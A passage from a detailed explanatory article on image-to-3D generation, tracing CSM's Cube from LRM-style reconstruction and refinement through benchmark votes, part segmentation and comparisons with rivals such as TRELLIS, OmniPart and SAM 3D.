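LRM next turns the flat picture into a volume. It stores the volume as a *triplane*, which is three square grids at right angles to each other, like the floor and two adjoining walls of a room with the chair in it. The network starts with the same 3,072 tokens for every object, 32 × 32 for each grid. It then uses a *transformer*, the type of network behind large language models, to fill them with information from the picture.

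In an operation called *cross-attention*, each layer of the transformer compares every grid token with every image token. For each grid token, the comparisons give weights that add up to 1, and the token takes in a mixture of the image tokens in those proportions. A grid token near the top of the backrest might draw mostly on the patches that show the top rail. The grid tokens then exchange information with one another in the same way (*self-attention*), so what the picture shows of one armrest can influence the other. The network learned in training which patch belongs where in space.

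After the last layer, the software enlarges each grid to 64 × 64. For a point $(x, y, z)$, it looks up $(x, y)$ on one grid, $(y, z)$ on the second and $(x, z)$ on the third, then passes the values to a small network that returns a density and a colour. This is a NeRF, and the formula for the three points on a ray applies unchanged.

An older algorithm, *Marching Cubes*, then makes the mesh. It divides the space into small cubes and checks the density at every corner. If some corners of a cube are inside the chair and others are outside, the surface must pass through that cube, so the algorithm puts triangles there.

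On one Nvidia A100 chip, the transformer stage, which works out the object from the picture, takes about 1.14 seconds. Getting a mesh out of the NeRF takes longer, with about 1.14 seconds for looking up the points and 1.91 for Marching Cubes. Hong and colleagues put the whole process at five seconds.

They trained the model, which has 500 million parameters, on around a million objects. These included 730,648 digital assets, each rendered from 32 random viewpoints, and videos of real objects. For each input picture, the training software rendered the predicted object from $V$ viewpoints and minimised

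$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}(\hat{x}_v, x_v) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPIPS}}(\hat{x}_v, x_v)\Big)$$

where $\hat{x}_v$ is the rendering and $x_v$ the true picture. The first term compares pixels, and the second compares more abstract features that correspond better to how similar two pictures look to people. The network gets only one view as input, but the loss also covers the sides it did not receive, so it has to learn what the backs of things usually look like.

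LRM comes close to combining Kulkarni's two approaches from 2015. Like DC-IGN, it needs only one pass, but it produces a 3D scene that software can convert into a mesh.

Its weakness is that it gives one answer where several are possible. Suppose half the chairs that look like this from the front have a dark back panel (brightness 0.2) and the other half have a pale one (0.8). The prediction with the smallest average squared error is then 0.5, a grey that none of the chairs has. The second term of the loss may reduce this effect, but hidden surfaces are still likely to be somewhat blurred.

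Later systems first use a diffusion model to determine what an object's unseen sides look like. According to *A Survey on 3D Human Avatar Modeling* (2024), Instant3D generates several views of an object from a text prompt, then reconstructs the object from them with a large transformer. If the diffusion model generates a pale back, the transformer can copy it. Bensadoun, Monnier and colleagues (2024) divide the work the same way in *Meta 3D Gen*. Their diffusion network samples the views, which leaves little to infer for their reconstruction network, which always gives the same output for the same views. They also note that such methods work less well when the views are inconsistent, for instance if a stripe on the seat is in a slightly different place in each.

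LGM, another of these systems, replaces the triplane with Gaussian splats, which render quickly and use little memory, according to *StdGEN* (2024). A game developer who wants a mesh has to convert the splats.

*TripoSR* (Tochilkin, Pankratz and colleagues, 2024) describes the fastest model of the group, which stayed closer to LRM. It improved on LRM's training data, design and training methods, and makes a mesh in under half a second. Stability AI and Tripo AI released it in March 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use it. *SF3D* (2025), which presents a successor, illustrates faults in TripoSR's meshes that an artist would notice: lighting baked into the colours, artefacts from Marching Cubes, and colours stored at the vertices instead of in a texture, so that a fine wood grain needs a great many vertices.

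### Cube's draft and refinement

Cube also worked in stages. According to CSM's *Quick Primer on Image-to-3d*, a manual for developers, Cube made four "spins" from an uploaded picture in about a minute. The user chose one, and Cube made a preview mesh from it in about another minute. The user could then send the preview for refinement. A later version of the manual, *Quick Primer on Image-to-3D*, describes the spin as a video.

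A spin presumably showed the object from all around, as the output of a multi-view diffusion model does. The simplest reading of CSM's "blend" is therefore that a diffusion model drew the views, a transformer turned them into a NeRF or something similar, and an algorithm extracted the mesh. This is inference, but the design would have been normal for the time. *2D-to-3D Goes Mainstream*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that most of the recent work on the problem built on LRM. The manual's two minutes is longer than the "seconds" in CSM's announcements. The announcements may have counted only the reconstruction, or the manual may have allowed for waiting and file transfers.

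Refinement took far longer. CSM said in February 2024 that it took tens of minutes, and the later manual lists up to 10 minutes for a fast version and up to 90 for a slow one. Bensadoun and colleagues, who ran Cube 2.0 at its highest quality settings for their July 2024 paper, measured the whole process at about an hour. They put the first stage alone at about 15 minutes, so they may not have used the fast draft.

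An hour per object is close to DreamFusion's hour and a half, which suggests that refinement optimised each object separately. CSM's manuals contain a more direct clue. The sample server replies in *4 Get 3D Preview* and *5 Get 3D Refine* both label the job "dreamfusion" and have a start time that corresponds to 13 July 2023, sixteen days after CSM announced its image-to-3D system. The status messages for the two stages are "training_preview" and "training_refine", whereas a feed-forward generator does no training when a user uploads a picture.

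So the first version probably used score distillation or a close relative. The evidence for 2024 is weaker, because programmers often keep an old label after replacing the code behind it. CSM seems to have done this with "training_preview", which it still used as the status for previews after moving to a fast model. Refinement in 2024 took long enough that it may well have been optimisation too, but CSM did not say so.

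If it was, the two stages complement each other. DreamFusion starts from random weights and uses many of its rounds to find a rough shape, which is also when it can give the object a second face. An optimiser that starts from a finished draft already has the rough shape and can use its rounds to add detail. CSM's tutorials recommended slow refinement for objects with thin parts and for furniture, which would include the wooden chair. They also suggested making several variations with the fast version and keeping the best.

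CSM's "pixel alignment" setting let users choose how closely the refined object should follow the picture. High alignment kept the object faithful to the picture but made its textures and details smoother, while low alignment could produce sharper textures and shapes, though the object might look less like the picture.

It may seem odd that following a sharp picture more closely makes the result smoother. One explanation, assuming that refinement was optimisation, is that the software minimised a sum such as

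$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\lVert x_{\text{front}} - I \rVert^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SDS}}$$

where $I$ is the user's picture, $x_{\text{front}}$ the rendering from the same viewpoint and $\lambda$ the alignment setting. CSM published no such formula. Suppose the picture has a narrow stripe on the chair's seat, and the diffusion model favours a stripe one centimetre further left. With a high $\lambda$, neither term wins outright, and the compromise is a wide, faint stripe. With a low $\lambda$, the stripe moves to the left and stays sharp.

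CSM's developer manual, *1 Create Session*, describes a similar setting called "creativity", which defaults to the lowest level. CSM's *Frequently Asked Questions* contradicted itself on this setting, recommending high creativity to users who wanted a mesh that matched their picture and then higher creativity to those who didn't mind a deviation. Only the second recommendation agrees with the rest of CSM's documentation.

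CSM later eliminated the long wait. Its undated guide *Master the Settings for Image to 3D* describes a "Turbo" model that takes about 30 seconds and a "Base" model that takes one to three minutes, with no refinement stage.

### The test of March 2024

CSM trained the successor model on higher-resolution images, using a large cluster of Nvidia H100 chips. CSM's *State of the art Image to 3D in seconds* (2024) compares it with three public models, TripoSR, LGM and OpenLRM (an open reimplementation of LRM). Three people looked at more than 100 examples. For each example, they saw one spin from each system, in random order, and picked the best. They chose the spin from CSM's Cube 40.3 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from random picking.

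Luck is unlikely to explain Cube's share of the votes. If all 300 votes were independent, the standard error around the 25 percent expected by chance would be 2.5 percentage points, putting Cube's share about six standard errors above chance. The votes were not fully independent, because all three people judged the same examples. But even if they had agreed every time, leaving only 100 independent votes, Cube's share would be about three and a half standard errors above chance.

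The choice of examples and judges matters more. CSM built the benchmark, ran the test and had a product to sell. It did not say in its announcement how it chose the pictures or whether the judges had any experience with 3D work. Bensadoun and colleagues found in their own study that less experienced people tended to prefer sharp, vivid textures and to overlook even significant faults in the shape. A spin also hides much of what an artist would check, such as the topology and the UV map. There were only three judges, so each person's taste decided a third of the votes.

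The system most often picked as the favourite out of four could also still lose to one of the others in a direct comparison. The judges preferred one of the other systems 59.7 percent of the time, so the runner-up must have had at least a third of that, or 19.9 percent. CSM said that Cube beat the runner-up considerably. Suppose the shares had been 40 percent for Cube, 30 for TripoSR and 15 each for LGM and OpenLRM. If everyone who chose LGM or OpenLRM liked TripoSR second best, TripoSR would have beaten Cube by 60 to 40 in a direct comparison. TripoSR and OpenLRM both descend from LRM, so they may well have split votes.

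The rivals were a reasonable choice for testing a fast draft, and TripoSR had come out that same month. But OpenLRM and LGM may not have been very strong. Wizwand's *3D Object Reconstruction on GSO*, a page of benchmark results, lists an average surface error on scans of household objects of 0.160 for OpenLRM and 0.195 for LGM, compared with 0.111 for TripoSR. CSM did not include any commercial generators, and outside comparisons with them, such as the votes on 3D Arena, came later.

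CSM claimed that its refinement stage, aimed at professional artists, outperformed the best available techniques, but it supported this only with example pictures, not a vote. It promised to release the benchmark and the complete results. No later title on CSM's blog mentions that release.

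## From single objects to animated scenes and parts, 2024 to 2025

Image-to-3D generators usually produce one continuous mesh. Suppose an artist has drawn a robot character with its left arm resting against its chest. The generator may join the arm and chest into a single surface. When an animator raises the arm, the triangles between them stretch. Cutting the arm free leaves a hole in the chest, because the generator never made a surface there. The artist has to make similar cuts before swapping the robot's head or giving it a glass visor.

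CSM's *Production-grade Asset Workflows*, a set of tutorials, shows how much work remained after Cube had made a mesh. A stone sculpture, which has no moving parts, needed just under an hour and a half of finishing. A cartoon character needed 6.6 hours, including two and a half hours of resculpting, on top of an hour or more in Cube. For an axe, the artist spent half an hour building a new handle. CSM said its tools sped up such work drastically, but gave no times for making the same objects without them.

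### A diffusion model as the renderer

CSM's February 2024 release enabled Cube to rig humanoid meshes automatically, apply motions from a library and generate animations from text prompts. A user could, for example, type that a robot should wave. Users still had to rig non-humanoid objects, such as a folding chair, by hand.

The same release included a rendering engine that used a diffusion model to draw the final video. The user placed animated meshes in surroundings made of Gaussian splats, and the software passed the state of this scene to the model. CSM presented the design as an option between a conventional game engine and one learned entirely by a neural network.

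A conventional engine needs explicit assets, skeletons, animations and programs. CSM called this approach flexible but hard to learn with gradient descent, which works by small corrections and is also used to fit a NeRF to photographs. A script that opens a door when the robot comes near either works or crashes, and small corrections don't turn a crashing script into a working one.

A learned engine is a world model, such as Google DeepMind's Genie. CSM acknowledged that these models generalise impressively but said they are hard to control and program. If the robot walks behind a crate, for example, no list of objects outside the network records the robot's position, so a developer can't simply move it two metres to the left.

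In CSM's hybrid, the 3D scene stores the robot's position and pose, and ordinary code can change both. The diffusion model adds lighting and surface detail that would otherwise take an artist a long time. The argument for this approach is good for position but weaker for appearance, because the scene fixes where the robot's chest is, but a diffusion model can still draw five rivets on it in one frame and six in the next. Someone also has to program what happens when the robot kicks the crate.

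CSM described the engine as real-time, but in the same post it expected the technique to power game engines only once the technique became faster. CSM published no frame rate.

### UV maps and agents

On 31 May 2024, CSM announced "AI-Generated Assets with Human-like UVs", illustrated with an owl and its UV map. Automatic unwrapping tools often cut a surface wherever it bends sharply, which can split a robot's arm into dozens of small pieces. An artist would more likely make one cut along the inside of the arm, where few players would notice the seam, and lay the arm out as a single piece that is easy to recognise and paint.

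Larger companies had the same problem. According to 80 Level's *Meta's AI Generates UVs Using Blender's Tool*, Meta's texture generator used Blender's automatic Smart Project function for objects without a suitable UV map, and Meta filtered out objects when this failed. "Human-like" UV maps are also hard to score because artists unwrap the same object differently. NVIDIA's *UV Layout Best Practices* describes the choice of method as a matter of personal preference.

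CSM's UV remapper became one step in a longer routine. CSM's *Stylized Multimodal 3D Generation* describes the typical order as generating an object whole or in parts, retexturing it, remapping the UVs, reassembling the pieces in Blender and animating the result. In CSM's tutorials, UV work took 30 minutes of the 6.6 hours spent on the cartoon character, or about 8 percent, so even a perfect remapper would have saved relatively little time.

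In October 2024, CSM announced a much broader attempt to automate the finishing work. Its *Generative Agents to Control 3D Tools and Beyond* (2024) proposed an AI agent that would operate Blender, ZBrush or any other program as a person does, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. CSM argued that generators learn from finished objects, without the long series of actions artists take to make them. Its Windows and Mac app would record artists at work, and the agent would learn from the recordings. Given a goal such as retopologising the robot, the agent would divide it into subgoals, perhaps importing the mesh and then drawing rings of faces around each elbow, and carry them out with clicks and keystrokes.

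CSM planned to train the agent partly by reinforcement learning, and acknowledged that it is hard to define a reward for tasks this long. Mesh quality is difficult to quantify, and if a mesh is bad after 400 clicks, it is difficult to work out which click caused the problem.

An agent that can use any program can also do a lot of damage, and the risks CSM mentioned were hacking, manipulation of social media and breaches of privacy. As precautions, it screened prompts, checked planned workflows for malicious steps and offered to run the agent on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be kept separate from the user's files.

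CSM opened a waiting list with the announcement but gave no results. It was still training the agent for retopology, UV maps and materials, and planned to release a test set for researchers. Six months later, CSM still said it would add full computer use over time. By then it had released a simpler agent that controlled Blender through code.

### From a prompt to a Blender scene

CSM's *Text to 4D Worlds with Model Context Protocol (MCP)* introduced this tool on 18 April 2025. The fourth dimension is time, since the objects can move.

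The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for a program to offer a language model a list of functions, called tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and its inputs, and the program runs the tool and returns the result to the model.

The sample prompt in CSM's *Text to 4D Worlds*, the accompanying tutorial, asks for an empty scene, a simple table, a chair from CSM next to it, and the words "CSM x MCP" above the chair in shiny purple metal. Glama's *blender_mcp_server.py*, a copy of CSM's code that is apparently newer than the launch version, shows how the software can carry this out:

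1. The user types the prompt into Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant. The language model calls `get_scene_info`, which returns the names and positions of up to ten objects, and then deletes what is there.
2. To make the table, the model can call `create_object` five times, for a top and four legs, with a position and size for each box. An add-on inside Blender receives each call, runs it and sends back the result.
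3. For the chair, the model calls `search_csm_models`. The add-on sends the word "chair" to CSM's server for a *vector search*, which compares lists of numbers that represent meaning instead of looking for matching words. By default it asks for up to 20 models.
4. The model picks one and calls `import_csm_model`. The add-on downloads the file, loads it into Blender and returns the chair's bounding box, meaning its lowest and highest coordinates in each direction.
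5. The model uses the box to resize the chair and put it in place with `modify_object`.
6. None of the basic tools makes lettering or sets how metallic a surface is, so the model writes Python code for both and sends it to Blender to run.

Step 5 is simple arithmetic. Suppose the table top runs from x = −0.6 to 0.6 metres, and the chair starts in the middle of it, 2 metres tall and 1 metre wide. At half size, the chair is 1 metre tall and 0.5 metres wide. To leave a 10 cm gap, its centre has to be at x = 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.95 metres.

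The box doesn't show which way a chair faces, because it is the same whether the chair faces the table or has its back to it. The add-on, BlenderMCP, has no dedicated command that sends the model a picture of the scene. Unless the model writes its own code to get one, it may leave the chair facing away from the table.

The chair in this example already existed. CSM chose to retrieve objects from the user's library or its public collection because generating them inside Blender would have taken too long. A user who wanted a particular robot had to make it in Cube first. The motion was ready-made too. At launch, a prompt such as "animate the robot to dance" selected a motion from a fixed library. In the later code, the user has to download one from Mixamo, a library of character animations, and CSM's server then combines it with the mesh, which takes 30 to 60 seconds or more.

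Letting a language model write code that runs immediately is risky. A comment in CSM's add-on calls the function that does this powerful but potentially dangerous. Blender later published its own MCP server with a warning that nothing prevents model-written code from deleting a user's data or sending it elsewhere.

### SAM 2 and CSM's reliance on open source

None of these tools changed the fused mesh. To get separate parts, CSM started with the picture, where a program can split the robot's arm from its chest before any 3D shape exists.

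CSM used Segment Anything Model 2 (SAM 2), an open-source model that Meta released in July 2024, to separate objects into parts. When a user clicks on a robot's arm, for example, SAM 2 returns a mask of it. CSM's software then makes a 3D model of each component. According to Meta (2025), this produced assets with separate parts, ready for rigging and animation.

In the manual version of the workflow, CSM had users select each piece of the picture, generate a mesh for it, and scale and assemble the pieces in Blender. Segmentation leaves two problems for later steps. A mask covers only visible pixels, so if a robot's arm hides a third of its chest, the chest's mask has an arm-shaped gap. A click on the robot's hand could also mean the hand, the arm or the whole robot, so somebody has to decide how finely to divide the figure.

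Kulkarni told Meta that open-source software was "almost like an extended massive research team that we can't afford". He said that CSM could not have got as far as it did without it, and that segmentation models for images and video were outside the company's expertise. Meta published the interview to promote its own open models, so it was likely to be favourable. But CSM also drew on open-source work for its Blender tool, whose documentation credits an existing project called Blender MCP. Relying on open models had a drawback for CSM, since any rival could also use SAM 2, and later in 2025 Meta itself released SAM 3D.

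### Image-to-Kit

On 28 May 2025, CSM released a feature that automated the division of objects into parts. CSM's *Image-to-Kit* (2025) compares this process to how people look at a drawing, first identifying the parts and then putting them together. The idea came from language models, which solve harder problems when they use more computation to produce an answer. Image-to-Kit tries several times to divide the object. Each time, it identifies parts, infers what is hidden and checks that the pieces are consistent in space. It then outputs the set that best matches the picture.

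For the robot, one attempt might treat the left arm and the chest as a single part because they touch in the drawing. A second might separate them but leave a gap in the chest. A third might separate them and fill in the chest behind the arm. If the third attempt's parts also fit together, the software should choose it.

Suppose a single attempt divides the robot correctly 40 percent of the time. If the attempts are independent and the software always recognises a correct one, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

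$$1 - 0.6^n$$

or 87 percent for four attempts and 98 percent for eight. The last four attempts cost as much as the first four and add only 11 percentage points. If every attempt fails for the same reason, say because the drawing really is ambiguous about where the arm ends, more attempts don't help at all.

Extra computation can also add detail, since the software can generate one part at a time. If a generator divides each object into 256 cells along its longest side, each cell on a robot 2 metres tall is 7.8 mm across, and a finger 15 mm thick spans about two cells. If the generator makes the hand separately, as an object 20 cm long, the same finger spans about 19. But the drawing may show very little of the finger, in which case the model has to invent most of the extra detail.

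Making a separate mesh for each part takes time on a graphics processor (GPU). At 30 seconds per mesh, roughly the speed of Cube's "Turbo" model, a robot with 12 parts takes six minutes, and meshing every part in each of four attempts would take 24 minutes. CSM said highly detailed assets took "several minutes of GPU computation", so the software probably compared most of its attempts before it made the meshes. To limit GPU time, CSM fixed the length of the process. According to *Image to Kit*, a page in CSM's developer manual, only paying customers could use the feature, and they could run only one session at a time.

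The parts also have to go back together. If the software makes each part separately and places each one correctly 95 percent of the time, the chance of getting all 12 right is $0.95^{12}$, or 54 percent. This may be why CSM promised an assembled mesh in its announcement but told users in its developer manual to assemble the parts by hand. Or the web app may have assembled the parts while the developer version did not. CSM's *One-click Art-Grade 3d Assets*, apparently a later tutorial, describes an option called "Parts with Auto-assembly", followed by automatic retopology in triangles or quadrilaterals.

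CSM did not explain how the assembly worked. *Assembler* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, June 2025) describes a similar pipeline. A model that handles both images and text lists the parts and produces a reference image of each, and an image-to-3D generator turns the images into meshes. The software then marks each mesh with a few points, and a diffusion model generates each point's position in the finished object. The software uses the old and new positions to calculate how to move and turn each part.

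Hidden surfaces are easier to reconstruct when the user supplies a second picture. A year before Image-to-Kit, CSM's *Sheet to 3D for Characters and Props* (2024) introduced a feature that combined front and back views, even if the character's pose differed between them. Image-to-Kit went back to using one picture, so the software had to infer whatever that picture didn't show.

CSM called the resulting mesh quality unprecedented but published no measurements. A useful test would have measured how often Image-to-Kit found the right parts, how well they fitted, and how much each extra minute of computing improved the result.

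### What OmniPart measured

Less than two months later, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) presented a different method, *OmniPart*, and measured how accurately it located the parts and reproduced their shapes. OmniPart also starts from one picture and masks, which can come from Meta's Segment Anything models. It first makes a coarse 3D version of the whole object out of small cubes, or voxels. A transformer then predicts a box around each part, and a second network fills in all the parts at the same time.

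The boxes are deliberately a little too large, because the second network can discard voxels that belong to a neighbouring part but can't recover ones that the box left out. On 300 test objects, the boxes contained 86 percent of the voxels they should have. Without the masks, this fell to 67 percent, which suggests that segmentation of the kind CSM got from SAM 2 substantially improves the boxes.

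Yang and colleagues then compared the finished shapes with the true ones. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of the generated surface that lies close to the true one with the share of the true surface that lies close to the generated one. Part123 and PartGen are earlier part-based methods. In the third row, a standard generator called TRELLIS makes the finished mesh, and a program called PartField then cuts it into parts.

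| Method | Score for parts | Score for whole object | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part123 | 0.16 | 0.19 | about 15 min |
| PartGen | 0.30 | 0.69 | about 5 min |
| TRELLIS + PartField | 0.52 | 0.77 | not given |
| OmniPart | 0.59 | 0.80 | about 45 s |

OmniPart was clearly better than the two older methods but only moderately better than cutting up a finished mesh. The test was fairly lenient, since "close" meant within 5 percent of the object's size, or about 10 cm on a 2-metre robot, and the test objects came from the same collection as the training data.

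In theory, OmniPart and Image-to-Kit have opposite strengths. OmniPart generates all the parts in one shared space, so they are already in position. But a hand gets only its share of the coarse grid, while Image-to-Kit can zoom in on it. Nobody has published a test of the two on the same pictures, so it isn't known whether the extra minutes CSM's method takes produce a better 3D robot.

*Seg3DParts* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later outperformed OmniPart. Its method gives each part its own section of the picture and lets the parts exchange information throughout generation. On objects from a collection the team had not built, it scored 0.64 for parts and OmniPart scored 0.46, on a similar measure with the same 5 percent tolerance. Both methods received the correct masks, so the test did not cover finding the parts, which Image-to-Kit has to do itself.

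Parts that look right together can still fall apart as physical objects. *SNAP3D* (Tuan, Tsui and colleagues, 2026) tested generated parts in a physics simulation with gravity. Almost none of the objects from OmniPart and two other systems stayed together, because neighbouring parts overlapped or had nothing to hold them in place. After the researchers trimmed the overlaps and added pegs and sockets, 95 percent of the objects from their own pipeline were stable. This matters less in a game, where a skeleton can hold the robot's arm on, than in the simulated worlds CSM originally set out to build, where the arm should stay on because of its shape.

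## How Cube compared with rival generators, 2024 to 2026

The best outside evidence of Cube's quality comes from 3D Arena, a public voting site. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, launched the site in June 2024. As of 30 May 2025, Cube ranked first among 19 systems, based on 123,243 votes from 8,096 people. CSM's own test in March 2024 had three judges.

### The votes and the Elo rating

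Ebert, who runs the site, took 1,630 text prompts, had an image generator draw each one as a single object on a white background, and picked 100 of the pictures for clarity. Some show physically impossible objects, since people give such pictures to 3D generators too. Visitors see two systems' versions of an object side by side, without the systems' names. They can turn the objects, zoom in and switch to a wireframe view that shows the polygons before choosing the version they prefer. The site deliberately gives them little guidance on what to look for. The median voter cast eight votes.

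The site turns the votes into a ranking with *Elo ratings*, a system that comes from chess. If systems A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that A wins is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After the vote, A's new rating is

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and $K$ sets how far a single vote can move a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. Beating a strong opponent therefore earns more points than beating a weak one. Every system on 3D Arena starts at 1200, and a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1.

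These are some of the results at the end of May 2025:

| Rank | System | Elo | Votes | Win rate | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cube | 1405 | 3,027 | 83.3% | Splat |
| 2 | TRELLIS (splat version) | 1384 | 3,648 | 80.1% | Splat |
| 3 | Strawberrry | 1382 | 4,892 | 80.9% | Mesh |
| 4 | Strawb3rry | 1370 | 5,121 | 79.4% | Mesh |
| 5 | TRELLIS (mesh version) | 1306 | 4,877 | 67.0% | Mesh |
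| 7 | Hunyuan3D-2 | 1298 | 4,195 | 65.5% | Mesh |
| 9 | Meshy | 1243 | 7,023 | 58.1% | Mesh |
| 16 | LGM | 1100 | 10,344 | 32.7% | Splat |
| 17 | TripoSR | 1089 | 10,296 | 31.4% | Mesh |

Strawberrry and Strawb3rry are anonymous entries, which the site accepted in its early days.

Cube's lead over the splat version of TRELLIS, a generator from Microsoft, was 21 points. Its expected win rate against TRELLIS was therefore

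$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-21/400}} \approx 0.53$$

or about 53 contests in 100. Cube's lead over Meshy, a commercial rival, was much larger. The 162 points between them correspond to an expected win rate of 72 percent.

A 21-point lead could also be partly luck, because Elo ratings change with every vote. If $K$ were 32, a common value in chess, one loss to TRELLIS would lower Cube's rating by 17 points and put TRELLIS ahead, 1401 to 1388. If $K$ were 4, TRELLIS would need six wins in a row over Cube to take the lead. Ebert doesn't give the value of $K$, but reports that the ranking patterns stayed consistent over time.

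The win rates separate the two systems more clearly. If the votes were independent, the gap between 83.3 and 80.1 percent would be about 3.4 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. But the two systems may not have faced the same opponents. Strawberrry won a larger share of its contests than the splat version of TRELLIS but has a lower rating, presumably because its opponents were weaker on average. So Cube was among the top two or three systems on the site, but its lead over TRELLIS is much less certain.

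### A splat among meshes

CSM sold meshes for game engines, but its entry on 3D Arena was a Gaussian splat. Sixteen of the 19 systems competed with meshes. Voters somewhat preferred splats, so a fair comparison with those sixteen requires lowering Cube's rating.

Ebert offers two possible figures for the ratings gap between splats and meshes. Splats rated 16.6 points higher on average, and 78 points higher for TRELLIS, the only system that competed in both formats.

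| Assumed splat advantage | Cube's adjusted rating | Place among mesh systems | Expected win rate against Strawberrry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1405 | 1st | 53% |
| 16.6 points | 1388 | 1st | 51% |
| 78 points | 1327 | 3rd | 42% |

The smaller correction is hard to defend. It compares different systems, so it mixes the effect of the format with the quality of the generators. Only three systems entered splats, and the average weights each by its number of votes. LGM, an early 2024 model that did badly, received 61 percent of the splat votes and lowers the average. If all systems count equally, the splat advantage rises from 16.6 to about 84 points. Cube's own rating is also part of the average, so a better Cube would have made the correction larger.

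The 78-point gap between TRELLIS's splat and mesh versions is a better guide, because the same underlying model produced both. But the figure comes from a single system. TRELLIS uses separate networks to turn its internal description of an object into a mesh or a splat. If the mesh network is weaker, part of the gap reflects that weakness and would not apply to Cube. CSM's conversion from splat to mesh could also have lost more than 78 points.

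Cube's rank doesn't depend much on the exact size of the splat advantage, though. Cube would stay in the top three for any advantage below 99 points, the gap between it and the mesh version of TRELLIS. Because the public leaderboard leaves out anonymous entries, Cube would still have ranked first among mesh systems there.

### What the voters rewarded

Game developers need clean topology, but 3D Arena's voters mostly didn't reward it. The clearest example is InstantMesh, which makes a mesh from a picture. It had a rating of 1278, while IM-MA, an entry that passed InstantMesh's output through MeshAnything, had a rating of 1016. MeshAnything is an automatic retopology program that cuts the number of polygons. The 262-point gap means that voters should prefer the version without retopology 82 percent of the time.

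A mesh with under a thousand polygons also loses fine detail, so this isn't a pure test of topology. Colour also had a large effect, with textured models rated 144 points higher on average than untextured ones. There were exceptions, such as Hi3DGen, which makes untextured meshes but ranked above several systems that add colour.

Ebert suggests that people judge quickly and go by what they notice first. The visual system processes colour and brightness within about a fifth of a second, while geometric detail takes longer. The votes fit this explanation but can't confirm it, since the site didn't measure what people looked at. Ebert proposes a second vote, in which people would see only the wireframe and polygon count, to give each system a separate rating for topology.

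A high rating is still useful to a shop that wants a rotating image of a sofa on its website, but much less useful to an animator who has to bend a character's elbow.

CSM (2025) announced its result on 3 March 2025, about three months before the end-of-May ranking. It called itself "a top performer" in the headline, but in the text it claimed first place and said that the ranking confirmed its lead in generating "production-ready 3D assets". Voters on 3D Arena had not tested whether the assets were production-ready, since they didn't have to rig a Cube character or load one into a game engine. CSM also didn't mention that Cube had competed as a splat. In the same announcement, Kulkarni was more modest about the technology, saying that AI could automate tasks such as retopology but that human modellers would always play a crucial role.

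### Free models that generate the shape itself

TRELLIS and Tencent's Hunyuan3D-2 came out between late 2024 and early 2025. Both are *open-weight* models, meaning anyone can download the trained network and run it. Unlike LRM and its relatives, they run the diffusion process on the 3D shape itself, so they can generate one of two possible chair backs instead of blurring them together.

TRELLIS and Hunyuan3D-2 store shapes in different ways. TRELLIS divides space into a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 cells, finds the cells that the surface passes through, which can number more than 20,000, and generates a list of numbers for each. Hunyuan3D-2 uses a *VecSet*, which compresses the whole object into a few thousand tokens. A decoder can use these tokens to calculate the distance from any point to the nearest surface, with a negative sign for points inside the object. The Marching Cubes algorithm then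 draws the mesh where the distance is zero.

Using fewer tokens saves a lot of computation. In ordinary self-attention, every token interacts with every other, so 20,000 tokens need 400 million comparisons, while 3,072 need about 9.4 million. But VecSet tokens have no fixed positions, so a network generating a chair has to determine where the armrest is as well as what it looks like. Generating an image is easier because the position of every pixel is set in advance.

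*LATTICE*, a paper by Lai, Zhao and colleagues from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, combines the two approaches. An existing generator, such as Hunyuan3D-2 or TRELLIS, first makes a rough mesh. The system converts the mesh into coarse cells and attaches each token to the centre of a cell. A second network then generates the detailed shape, with the position of every token already known.

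The encoder originally learned from points on the surface, but the cell centres lie only near it. Lai and colleagues therefore shifted the surface points by small random amounts during training so that the network could handle imprecise positions. In a test with 4,096 tokens and a grid of 128 cells per side, this cut the reconstruction error by about 31 percent compared with the original method.

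The largest LATTICE model has 4.5 billion parameters. It trained on up to 6,144 tokens per object, but users can run it with up to 30,720 for more detail, without retraining. In a preference study, LATTICE beat four unnamed commercial models by 23 to 59 percentage points. If there were no ties, the narrowest margin was about 62% to 38%, equivalent to a lead of about 80 Elo points. That is nearly four times Cube's lead over TRELLIS, though the study used different images and came from LATTICE's developers.

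### SAM 3D and photographs of real rooms

Meta released SAM 3D on 19 November 2025, about two months before the sale of CSM, and published its weights and code. Chen and colleagues report that people preferred the objects SAM 3D generated from photographs of real scenes to those of rival systems by at least 5 to 1. On the Elo scale, odds of 5 to 1 correspond to a difference of 280 points.

SAM 3D's advantage depended heavily on the pictures. On the 1,000 shapes that artists had built from photographs, it scored 0.234 for how closely its surfaces matched the artists', and the best rival scored 0.163. This scale runs from 0 to 1, like the one in the OmniPart comparison, but the tolerance is much tighter. Chen and colleagues also tested the systems on the 100 pictures from 3D Arena. These have no correct shapes for comparison, so two automatic measures scored how well each object resembled its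 picture. SAM 3D led TRELLIS by only 0.371 to 0.370 on one measure and trailed another open system, TripoSG, by 0.149 to 0.153 on the other.

Cube's main users in games started from concept art, which looks more like the 3D Arena pictures, so SAM 3D was probably not much better for them than existing tools. It was a bigger threat in furniture and online shopping, where a photo may show a chair half hidden behind a table. CSM had a customer there, 3D Cloud, whose chief executive expected the partnership to at least halve the time it took to make 3D content. According to Meta's *Introducing SAM 3D* (2025), Facebook Marketplace was already using SAM 3D in a feature that shows buyers how a lamp or table would look in their room.

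SAM 3D also had weaknesses that competitors could improve on. Meta acknowledges that its moderate resolution limits detail in complex objects and can distort reconstructions of a whole person. The model predicts objects one at a time and was not trained on how they touch, so a reconstructed cup may sink into its table.

### Speed and usable meshes in 2026

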